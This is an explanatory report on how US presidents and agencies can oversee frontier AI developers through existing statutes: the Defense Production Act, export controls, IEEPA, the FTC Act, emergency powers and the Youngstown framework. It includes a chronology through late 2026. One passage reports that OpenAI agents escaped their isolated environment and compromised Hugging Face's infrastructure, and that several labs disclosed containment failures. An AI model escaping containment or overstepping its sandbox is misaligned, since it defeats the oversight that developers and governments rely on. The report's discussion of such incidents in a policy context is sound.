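# Governing advanced AI quickly with existing laws and emergency powers

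## What an existing authority is and how it becomes a binding order

An existing authority is a power that a statute already in force gives a government or one of its agencies. American presidents hold many such powers, over defence production, exports, sanctions, federal purchasing and national emergencies. Since 2023 two administrations have used several of them on companies that develop AI. Their main attraction is that the government can use them without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of the powers that might apply, warned that substantial federal legislation on AI could be many months or even years away. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* still listed mandatory federal testing of AI models as something Congress might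 consider.

Officials usually have to turn a statute into an instruction to a particular company, often in several steps. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, lets the president collect information from companies. An earlier executive order had passed that power to the Commerce Department. In October 2023 President Biden told Commerce to demand reports from developers of powerful AI models, and the department had begun to do so by the end of January 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Congress had last renewed the Act in 2018 and did not vote on the reporting demand.

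### What the powers act on

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That level rises as the technology improves, which makes it hard to draft a legal threshold.

One way to set a threshold is by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Biden's order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips that each complete 10^15 useful operations a second would reach it in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it is only a rough measure of what the finished model can do. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), relies on tested ability instead. The director of the National Security Agency uses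 a classified benchmark of hacking skills to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model".

Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer has no reliable way to get the weights back. Remote access means using a model over a network while it stays on the provider's servers, which is how most people use a chatbot. The provider can cut off a remote user at any time. A statute that plainly covers transferring a file may not cover answering questions remotely, and much of the legal argument over AI depends on that difference.

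### The forms a government act can take

| Form | Whom it binds | How quickly it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Federal agencies and officials; private companies only where the president has a power that reaches them | On signature, though the tasks in it may have deadlines weeks or months away |
| Agency rule with public comment | Everyone in the class the rule describes | Usually many months of drafting and comment, then generally 30 days or more after publication |
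| Order to one company | The company it names | At once |
| Contract term | The company that signs | When the contract starts |
| Emergency declaration | Nobody directly; it opens other powers | On signature |
| Voluntary request | Nobody | When the company agrees |

An executive order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress. The White House budget office and Justice Department lawyers normally review drafts, but a president who skips those steps faces no legal consequence. The weakness of an executive order is that a later president can revoke it. Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

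Trump's June 2026 order mostly gives agencies tasks to finish within 30 or 60 days. Its section on frontier models includes a disclaimer against reading it to authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed an export licence requirement on two models from one developer, Anthropic, which the Center for American Progress called a stark contradiction. That seems right as policy, but the two acts are legally compatible. The disclaimer covers only its own section, and a later clause preserves the authority agencies already have by law, so the order did not change the power Commerce used.

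Agency rules take longer and involve more people. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then publishes a final rule. For rules with the largest economic effects, the waiting period before the rule applies is 60 days. An agency can skip the proposal if it finds "good cause", meaning that the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, and examined 128 that agencies had issued without a prior proposal, about one in nine. Of the 128, 116 were "interim final rules", which apply first and invite comment afterwards, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of these. Rules on military or foreign affairs functions and on government contracts are exempt from the comment requirement, which matters for AI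 because much of the government's interest in it is military. Coghlan's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) notes that courts sometimes reject an agency's reasons for skipping comment and may then strike down the rule, though that is less likely if the agency takes comments later and issues a replacement.

An order to one company avoids the whole procedure. In June 2026 Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single firm that certain transactions now need a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Such an order can affect many people outside the company that receives it. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody.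 A priority-rated order under the Defense Production Act also goes to one company, which must accept it and fill it ahead of other work.

Contract terms bind a company because it has agreed to them, and the government can have considerable leverage as a customer. When Anthropic tried in early 2026 to keep limits on military uses of its Claude models in a contract, the defence secretary declared the company a supply chain risk, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

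An emergency declaration changes nothing for a company until officials use the powers it makes available. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, for example, the president can block transactions with a foreign element only after declaring an emergency.

A voluntary request needs no statute, so officials can use one when they doubt that any law lets them compel developers. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* in May that no existing law gave the president a sound basis for forcing developers to submit models for vetting, and that a short voluntary testing period would be enough. Trump's June order took roughly that approach. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also decline, which the Congressional Research Service lists as a possible gap. Outsiders have had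 difficulty judging the terms because, as Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions*, the White House had still not published the framework by mid-October.

### Four questions to ask of any power

The form of an act shows whom it binds and when. What the act can achieve depends on the power it is issued under, mainly on what triggers that power, what officials can apply it to, what they can require, and what happens to someone who disobeys.

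The conditions for using an existing authority range from very little to a formal finding by the president. On 11 June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum finding a possible direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act requires a finding in those words before the president can sponsor agreements among competing companies. The matter concerned munitions and supply chains, and The Jerusalem Post covered it in *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

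Statutory definitions usually determine what a power applies to. US export rules apply to "items", which include goods, software and data. They generally do not apply to software its makers have already published without restriction, so the Institute for Law & AI concluded that the rules cannot ordinarily stop the spread of open-source programs.

Section 705 applies to almost any company in the country, but it only lets the government obtain information. Priority-rated orders require more of companies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used these orders to speed up the production of masks and ventilators. Many AI proposals would instead require holding an industry back, and nobody used the orders for that purpose during the pandemic.

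Penalties vary widely. A wilful breach of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Wilfully refusing a demand under section 705 carries a maximum of one year in prison and a $10,000 fine, a negligible sum for a frontier developer. Declining a voluntary request is not illegal.

### The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

All this assumes that a statute exists. The standard guide to what happens when a president acts without one is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a U.S. Supreme Court case that arose from a labour dispute during the Korean War. Steelworkers and steel companies could not agree on terms, a federal board failed to settle the matter, and on 4 April 1952 the union gave notice of a national strike to begin five days later. According to the Court's opinion, President Truman believed that a stoppage would immediately endanger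 the supply of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Court ruled against the president.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote separately. His opinion, Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, has outlasted the main one as a guide for courts. He sorted presidential acts by how they stand towards Congress:

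1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation. His power is then at its greatest, since he has his own authority plus all that Congress can delegate, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the president relies on his own authority and the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
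3. The president acts against Congress's express or implied will. His power is at its "lowest ebb", and he keeps only what the Constitution gives him after subtracting whatever it gives Congress over the same subject.

The government conceded that no statute authorised the steel seizure. Jackson also found that Congress had not been silent, because it had already provided three ways to handle such cases. The government could seize a plant that disobeyed compulsory orders. It could also condemn property for public use, at the time partly under a title of the Defense Production Act that has since lapsed. If a strike threatened the wider economy, the Taft–Hartley Act would have let Truman order the men back to work for 80 days. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains that Congress had passed that act over his veto and that many saw it as anti-labour. Truman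 used none of the three, so his seizure counted as an act against Congress's will.

Officials therefore have good reason to cite a statute, however old. In its letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a section of the export regulations. If its reading of the law holds, the government is acting with Congress's authorisation, which is when Jackson thought its power was strongest. But if a court reads the statute more narrowly and finds no authorisation, its action may fall into the same category as the steel seizure.

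Jackson also declined to read an unwritten emergency power into the Constitution. He thought the founders may have suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He noted that German governments between the wars suspended constitutional rights more than 250 times in 13 years. Britain had also given its ministers enormous wartime powers, but Parliament supervised the ministers and could dismiss them. He concluded that such powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them. Defenders of broad executive action can also quote Jackson, because he wanted courts to allow "some latitude of interpretation for changing times", although he was discussing clauses of the Constitution, not statutes from 1950.

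### Whether a power exists, whether a use is lawful, whether it is wise

Jackson began his opinion by complaining that people confuse the validity of a power with the cause it serves. People often do the same when arguing about AI, and fail to distinguish whether a power exists, whether a particular use of it is lawful, and whether that use is wise.

In the case of the June letter, the questions of legal authority, factual basis and strategy are fairly easy to separate. Congress plainly gave Commerce power over exports, but it is disputed whether that power covers a model that customers use over the internet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the theory novel, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Mayer Brown did accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's fear a factual basis. Just Security's *The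 Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) found it difficult to find a coherent strategy in the administration's measures, a criticism that would still apply if the government won in court.

Careful writers hold mixed positions. Ball and Frazier favour testing models before release but doubt that the president can compel it. The Institute for Law & AI found the public arguments against Biden's reporting requirement legally dubious, but thought that such an aggressive peacetime use of section 705 raised troubling issues of executive overreach.

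### Chronology, October 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- By 29 January 2024: the Commerce Department starts requiring reports from AI developers.
- January 2025: Commerce issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which extends export controls to model weights; the Trump administration later adopts a policy of not enforcing it.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
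- February 2026: the Defense Department designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, a step that a federal judge later found unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center.
- May 2026: Trump delays an order on voluntary reporting of advanced models, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary testing framework.
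- 5 June 2026: Trump signs National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI for national security.
- 12 June 2026: Commerce requires Anthropic to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models.
- 26 June 2026: Commerce exempts selected organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.
- By 30 June 2026: Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues over the 12 June letter.
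- About 1 July 2026: Commerce lifts the controls on both models after Anthropic gives undertakings on security, DW reports.
- By 1 August 2026: the White House completes the testing framework and keeps it unpublished, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.
- By 30 September 2026: six companies sign a joint commitment on audits and internal controls, the subject of Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
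- 3 December 2026: the administration's AI task force and company leaders agree deadlines for four goals of their nonbinding accord, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

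## Which oversight tasks current US law can and cannot perform

In a July 2024 memorandum, the Institute for Law & AI concluded that the federal government would almost certainly need new legislation to create a full oversight system, one that tracks and licenses the chips, training and release of frontier models. The Institute thought presidents should very rarely create such a system on their own. The rest of the memorandum covers partial options in order of likely usefulness, including some that the Institute considered far-fetched.

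### How the 2024 ranking has held up

The Defense Production Act ranked first, followed by export controls, emergency powers, conditions on federal funding, and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Foreign investment review, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law ranked lower, and laws on biological and chemical weapons ranked last. The Institute also forecast how likely officials were to use each power, but not how likely a use was to survive in court, because that would depend too much on the details.

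At the top of its list, the Institute put further use of the Defense Production Act on AI, which it thought reasonably likely. President Trump then rescinded the order that required developers to report. Commerce still surveys other industries. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on 3D printing, which Newsroom America attributes to the Act. The forecast seems to have failed because the politics changed, and a later president could probably restart the reports.

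Export controls have mattered more than their second-place ranking suggests. The Institute expected new uses soon and drew attention to "is informed" letters, one of which had restricted Nvidia's chip sales to China and Russia in August 2022. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic applied the same device to a model. The legal dispute in 2026 has been mostly about whether a customer who uses a model remotely receives an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called treating remote use as an export "a considerable stretch". The Institute had instead expected the main problem to be the First Amendment, since courts in the 1990s had struck down export rules against publishing encryption software.

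In its memorandum, the Institute rated contract conditions reasonably likely, and the government did use its leverage as a customer. But the Institute had in mind terms that would make developers more careful, whereas the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on military use. The Institute's forecast that officials "may" make further use of IEEPA is too vague to be proved wrong.

The short answer now looks weaker where it concerns model release. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, describes the June letter, together with a request that OpenAI temporarily withhold its GPT-5.6 model, as a de facto licensing scheme. But neither measure licensed training, and Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) criticised the letter for containing no standards.

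### The four broadest powers, task by task

In the table below, "reached" means the ordinary use of a power covers the task. "Partly" means the power covers only some companies or part of the task, or covers it only under a reading of the law that no court has accepted.

| Task | Defense Production Act | Export rules | IEEPA | Federal contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning who trains what | Reached: section 705 covers almost any company | Partly: only what licence applications reveal | Partly: foreign customers of US cloud firms | Partly: contractors only |
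| Requiring tests | Partly: can demand existing results, with no clear power to order new tests | Partly: as the price of a licence | Partly: as a condition of foreign deals | Partly: contractors only |
| Requiring security for weights | Partly: can demand a description of the measures in place | Partly: can keep foreign persons away from weights | Partly: as a condition of foreign deals | Partly: contractors only |
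| Licensing training | Partly: by rationing chips, untried for AI | Not reached: training at home is not itself an export | Partly: foreigners who train on US clouds | Partly: contractors only |
| Licensing release | Not reached: voluntary agreements only | Partly: foreign users, on a disputed reading | Partly: foreign users and foreign models, with an exemption for informational materials | Partly: contractors only |
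| Stopping a released model | Not reached: orders put other work first and do not ban products | Partly: worked in June 2026, but cannot recall published weights | Partly: same limits as for release | Not reached: agencies can stop buying while others carry on |
| Receiving incident reports | Partly: on request | Partly: as a licence condition | Not reached: covers transactions, not accidents | Partly: contractors only |
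| Tracing chips | Partly: surveys give a snapshot | Partly: chips that go abroad | Partly: deals with foreign buyers | Partly: contractors' own chips |

Current US law fully reaches only one of the 32 cells, which concerns information. Most of the cells it partly reaches depend on a connection the company has chosen to have, such as a foreign customer, a foreign employee or a federal contract.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, cannot require developers to submit them and relies on volunteers. Sexton writes in *Check Before Launch* that CAISI's $15 million budget is also too small for systematic assessment, so it would need more money as well as the legal power to demand models.

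Another existing power would help the potential victims of a dangerous model. Ball and Frazier suggest that if CAISI found a model able to attack important computer systems, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could draw on its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to pay for work such as vulnerability assessments and threat hunting. The fund is open to local governments and private bodies, but CISA's director would first have to judge that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently".

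Companies still largely decide for themselves how to secure their model weights. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat this as a national security responsibility. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in December the six companies in the White House's nonbinding accord agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

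Incident reporting became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious containment failures that summer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's own news page (LawAI, 2026). The Institute's Mackenzie Arnold said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory ones, backed by a power to investigate. A House bill introduced in June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Another bill, which would require incident reports and outside audits, had cleared committee by mid-September, but neither it nor the others that had cleared committee had reached the House floor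 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The government has done more about chips, mainly at the border. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that Commerce issued an interim final rule in November 2026 to close a loophole, its first policy response to a scandal over Nvidia. By then, members of Congress were asking how Nvidia chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. None of the four powers gives officials a running record of who holds advanced chips inside the United States.

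### Consumer protection and the FTC

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

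The Institute for Law & AI saw the FTC's campaign on data security as a precedent for regulating AI. The agency had argued that careless handling of customers' data was unfair. Most of the companies it pursued settled and agreed to specified security practices and outside audits. In several cases, a company had to delete models built on illegally collected data. The FTC can act on likely harm before it happens. It can also pursue a firm that gives others the means to deceive, which might cover a developer that could have foreseen criminals misusing its model.

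FTC settlements could gradually produce something like a licensing system if courts accepted that releasing a model without proper precautions is unfair to consumers, which is a big assumption. The FTC has no tradition of dealing with weapons or national security, and in 2024 the Institute found little sign that it wanted to take on that work. The agency's power to conduct industry studies under section 6(b) is more solid. It lets the agency demand confidential business information from companies it has not accused of wrongdoing.

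### Emergency control of equipment under the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over certain equipment after proclaiming a war or national emergency. This power covers radio stations and any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kHz and 100 GHz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Read literally, the device definition might cover most computers in a data centre.

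On that reading, a president could shut down the machines that train or run a model, a broader power than most statutes give. But according to the Institute, no president has ever used the section, and nobody knows whether a court would treat servers as a navigational aid. Ball and Frazier dismissed the Act as a basis for vetting models because that use would require a strained interpretation that courts would probably reject.

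### Foreign investment and nuclear secrets

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks. It can negotiate terms to reduce a risk, or recommend that the president block or undo the deal. By the Institute's count in 2024, presidents had blocked six deals since 2012. All involved Chinese investors, and three of the targets made chips or chipmaking equipment. In 2018, Congress extended the committee's authority to some investments that don't give the investor control, partly because a Pentagon report had warned that China was buying minority stakes in American start-ups. CFIUS review is a well-used power with a clear legal basis, but it does not cover a developer whose investors are American.

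The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it. A capable model might work out such data from public sources. The Energy Department could in theory declare that any model failing certain safety criteria is likely to produce restricted data, and then require a permit for it. The attorney general can also ask a court to forbid an act that the department believes will break the law. The Institute thought this somewhat unlikely without new legislation. A developer could object that the permit was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, and the government might struggle to show in advance that the developer had reason to expect harm to the United States. The Act seems better used as a precedent for a system of classifying AI research under authority from Congress, as in *Governing AI R&D* (2025).

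| Task | FTC Act | Communications Act, s. 606(c) | Foreign investment review | Atomic Energy Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning who trains what | Reached: section 6(b) studies | Not reached: covers equipment, not information | Partly: firms with foreign investors | Not reached: covers nuclear data |
| Requiring tests | Partly: by settlement | Not reached: same reason | Partly: as a term of a deal | Partly: nuclear risks only |
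| Requiring security for weights | Partly: by settlement | Not reached: same reason | Partly: as a term of a deal | Partly: if weights count as nuclear data |
| Licensing training | Not reached: no approval in advance | Partly: by closing data centres in an emergency | Not reached: reviews investments, not training | Partly: nuclear risks only |
| Licensing release | Partly: by threat of suit | Partly: same route | Not reached: reviews investments, not products | Partly: nuclear risks only |
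| Stopping a released model | Partly: where consumers are at risk | Partly: same route | Not reached: same reason | Partly: by court order |
| Receiving incident reports | Partly: on request, in a study | Not reached: covers equipment, not information | Partly: as a term of a deal | Not reached: no duty tied to AI |
| Tracing chips | Partly: by a study of sellers | Not reached: same reason | Not reached: reviews who owns chip firms | Not reached: covers nuclear data |

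Some of the remaining statutes could stop a model even though they weren't written for that purpose. Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed, so a developer that had trained on 100,000 protected books could in the worst case owe $15 billion, and a court might also forbid further training on such material. The Institute expected Congress to step in before copyright suits halted American AI for long. The laws against biological and chemical weapons let the government sue to prevent someone from knowingly helping to develop such weapons. Nobody had used these laws against a general-purpose technology that a third party might misuse, and proving knowledge would be hard.

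### Rules for the industries that use AI

A different approach is to regulate the employers, lenders and landlords who use AI. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, by Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues, lists more than 80 steps that agencies could take under existing law. The Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact published it in June 2024. The steps cover White House offices, the Labor and Education departments, and housing and financial regulators. In 2020 the White House had asked agencies to list their existing powers over AI, but apparently only the health department answered in detail.

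*A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* (Klarman and Conner, 2024) gives examples of oversight that current law allows. The White House budget office could require federal contractors, which employ about a fifth of American workers, to test the automated systems they use to manage staff. Regulators could require credit agencies to disclose AI's role in a credit score, or guarantee that a person hears the appeal when an AI system helps to deny someone benefits. They could also use the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, to designate Amazon, Microsoft and Google as critical to the financial system, which would put their cloud businesses under Federal Reserve supervision.

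These powers are close to what the agencies already do, which probably makes many of them safer in court than a novel use of a Cold War statute, but Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues did not analyse the litigation risk. The sector powers also do little for the eight tasks in the tables. Even the cloud proposal is about financial stability, and it would not obviously entitle the Federal Reserve to ask what a customer was training.

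By 2026 the Center for American Progress was calling the administration's control over frontier models "unprecedented and dangerous". This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because the Center's earlier catalogue mostly proposed rules for particular industries and said that legislation would still be necessary.

### A dangerous model that never leaves the company

Suppose a US company trains a model that can plan serious cyberattacks. The company has American funding and no federal contract, and it lets only its own staff use the model. What could the government order the company to do today?

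The federal government could order an AI company to hand over information. While the Defense Production Act is in force, Section 705 would support a demand for records of the training run, the security measures and any test results, though a court might object if the demand went far beyond a traditional industry survey. The FTC could also seek information through a study. Officials would have to know which companies to ask. Biden's order covered companies that were developing a powerful model or intended to, whether or not they meant to sell it, and no comparable federal demand has replaced it.

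Several other powers are of little or no use in this case. CFIUS has no foreign investment to review, the government has no contract to which it could add terms, and IEEPA requires a foreign interest, which is absent here. Section 5 of the FTC Act is a poor fit because the model has no customers. The Atomic Energy Act would matter only if the model could produce nuclear weapons data.

Export law might still apply through the company's workforce. According to Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that answering a user's prompt releases a model's technology, but giving an employee access to the weights probably does. Commerce could therefore try to require a licence before employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents handle the weights. Its letter to Anthropic covered such employees until a second letter exempted them two weeks later, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful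 Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A company can determine its employees' nationality more easily than its customers', so it could move some employees to other work and keep the model running. Rozenshtein points out that the excluded employees might include researchers needed to fix the danger.

The government has no clear power to make this company test the model, protect the weights from theft or stop using the model. Officials could send priority-rated orders that filled the company's computers with defence work, or declare an emergency and close its data centre under the Communications Act. Either would be an unprecedented use of the statute involved. If the president ordered the company to stop without relying on a statute, he would have to rely on his own constitutional powers. His authority would at best fall in what Justice Jackson called the "zone of twilight", where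 the division of power between the president and Congress is uncertain. Otherwise, officials could only ask the company to take these steps, and it could refuse.

State law helps only somewhat. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but ARI found in August 2026 that no enacted law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A December 2025 executive order, listed in AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*, also directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider onerous.

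*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

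## Compelled reporting and compelled supply under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) began in 1950 with seven titles, of which three remain. Title I lets the president place orders that a company must fill first, and ration supplies. Title III lets him finance production. Title VII contains general provisions, including the power in section 705 to obtain information. Most of these powers end on a set date unless Congress renews them.

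All three depend on the meaning of "national defense", which Congress has widened several times. In 1950 the term covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003. Critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. A model that can break into banks or power grids can therefore fall within the definition even if the military never uses it.

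### Asking, ordering and paying

Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president demand reports, require companies to keep records, inspect their premises and property, and take sworn testimony. He need only consider the information necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act, which since 2003 has expressly included studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An official must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts, and the government must be sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data.

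In addition to the small fine for refusing, a company can face a court order to obey a subpoena and punishment for contempt if it still refuses. Section 706 also lets the president seek an injunction against any violation of the Act.

Title I gives the president two powers. The priorities power lets him impose priority-rated orders on any company he finds capable of performing them. The allocations power lets him distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2023) allows him to use either power when he deems it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Six agencies hold these powers by delegation. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, DO-rated orders go ahead of all unrated work, and DX-rated orders go ahead of DO-rated ones.

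The president must meet a stricter test to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without disrupting civilian supply enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controls on civilian distribution. The president could therefore issue a priority order for computing time without finding scarcity, but would probably need that finding to ration chips across the whole market.

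Under Title III the government can make or guarantee loans, pay subsidies, and buy products or promise to buy them. Before using section 303, which covers purchases and subsidies, the president must personally determine that the product is essential to the national defence and that Title III is the most cost-effective and expedient way to make up the shortfall. Projects that together exceed $50 million also need an act of Congress. The president can waive these limits in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall, and the Congressional Research Service notes that presidents do so with some regularity.

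Officials have already used Title III in industries related to AI. In March 2023 President Biden authorised spending on printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock. The deal relied on section 303, although that section doesn't mention buying shares. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that the government could attach tracking or licensing conditions to Title III contracts, but those conditions would bind only companies that wanted the money.

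### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to compel reporting. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automated hacking, and escaping human control by deception. Developers could not avoid reporting by adding safeguards to the version they gave users.

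Each company had to report on three subjects:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how it secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done in response.

Until NIST, the government's standards institute, wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

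Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a big enough computing cluster, a group of linked machines that developers use for training, had a separate duty to report its existence, location and total computing power. Commerce could set the technical thresholds and was to update them regularly. The order set provisional thresholds, and Commerce proposed changes in September 2024.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
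|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster: connections | Over 100 gigabits a second, within one data centre | Over 300 gigabits a second, with no mention of a single data centre |
| Cluster: maximum capacity | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second |
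| Frequency of reports | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |

A cluster at the threshold would complete 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, at its theoretical maximum speed, and in about a month at 40% of that speed. The government would therefore have learned from the cluster reports who could train a covered model within weeks, including owners who had announced no plan to do so.

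Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before their release (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The order could not guarantee this. Before NIST's guidance, section 4.2 required a company to report the results of tests it had conducted, but not to conduct any. The section also did not let Commerce block the release of a model with alarming results.

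### The first survey and the unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning covered models. At that stage, Boak reported, companies had agreed on categories of safety test but did not have to follow a common standard, so the government would have had trouble comparing different developers' results.

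The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have made this single survey a permanent reporting requirement. Each quarter, a company would have to email Commerce if it had conducted a training run above the threshold or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. Commerce would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop.

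Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the survey would take them a combined 5,000 hours or so a year. Split evenly among 15 companies, that is roughly 330 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time. That burden was trivial for businesses of this size, even if the estimate was several times too low.

The order lists only three kinds of report, but the draft described section 4.2 as requiring a fourth, on any "other information" about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. Commerce's questions also "may not be limited to" the listed topics, which would have given officials considerable freedom to widen the inquiry later.

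Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump rescinded the order. The department's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the proposal at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). That was probably inertia, since the administration had abandoned the policy behind it, and an agenda entry imposes no duty on anyone. But the revocation removed only Biden's instruction to Commerce, and left in place the 2012 executive order under which the department runs its surveys.

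### Does a power to survey industry cover safety reports?

Commerce's legal argument started from the defence industry's need for AI. Manufacturers already used AI models in aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software, and more capable models would probably improve these products. The government therefore needed to know who was building these models and whether it should encourage more of them. It also needed to know whether an enemy could steal or sabotage the models, and whether they were reliable, because an unpredictable model in a weapon could kill people. Commerce concluded that it needed an ongoing assessment because the technology was changing quickly and a single assessment would soon be out of date.

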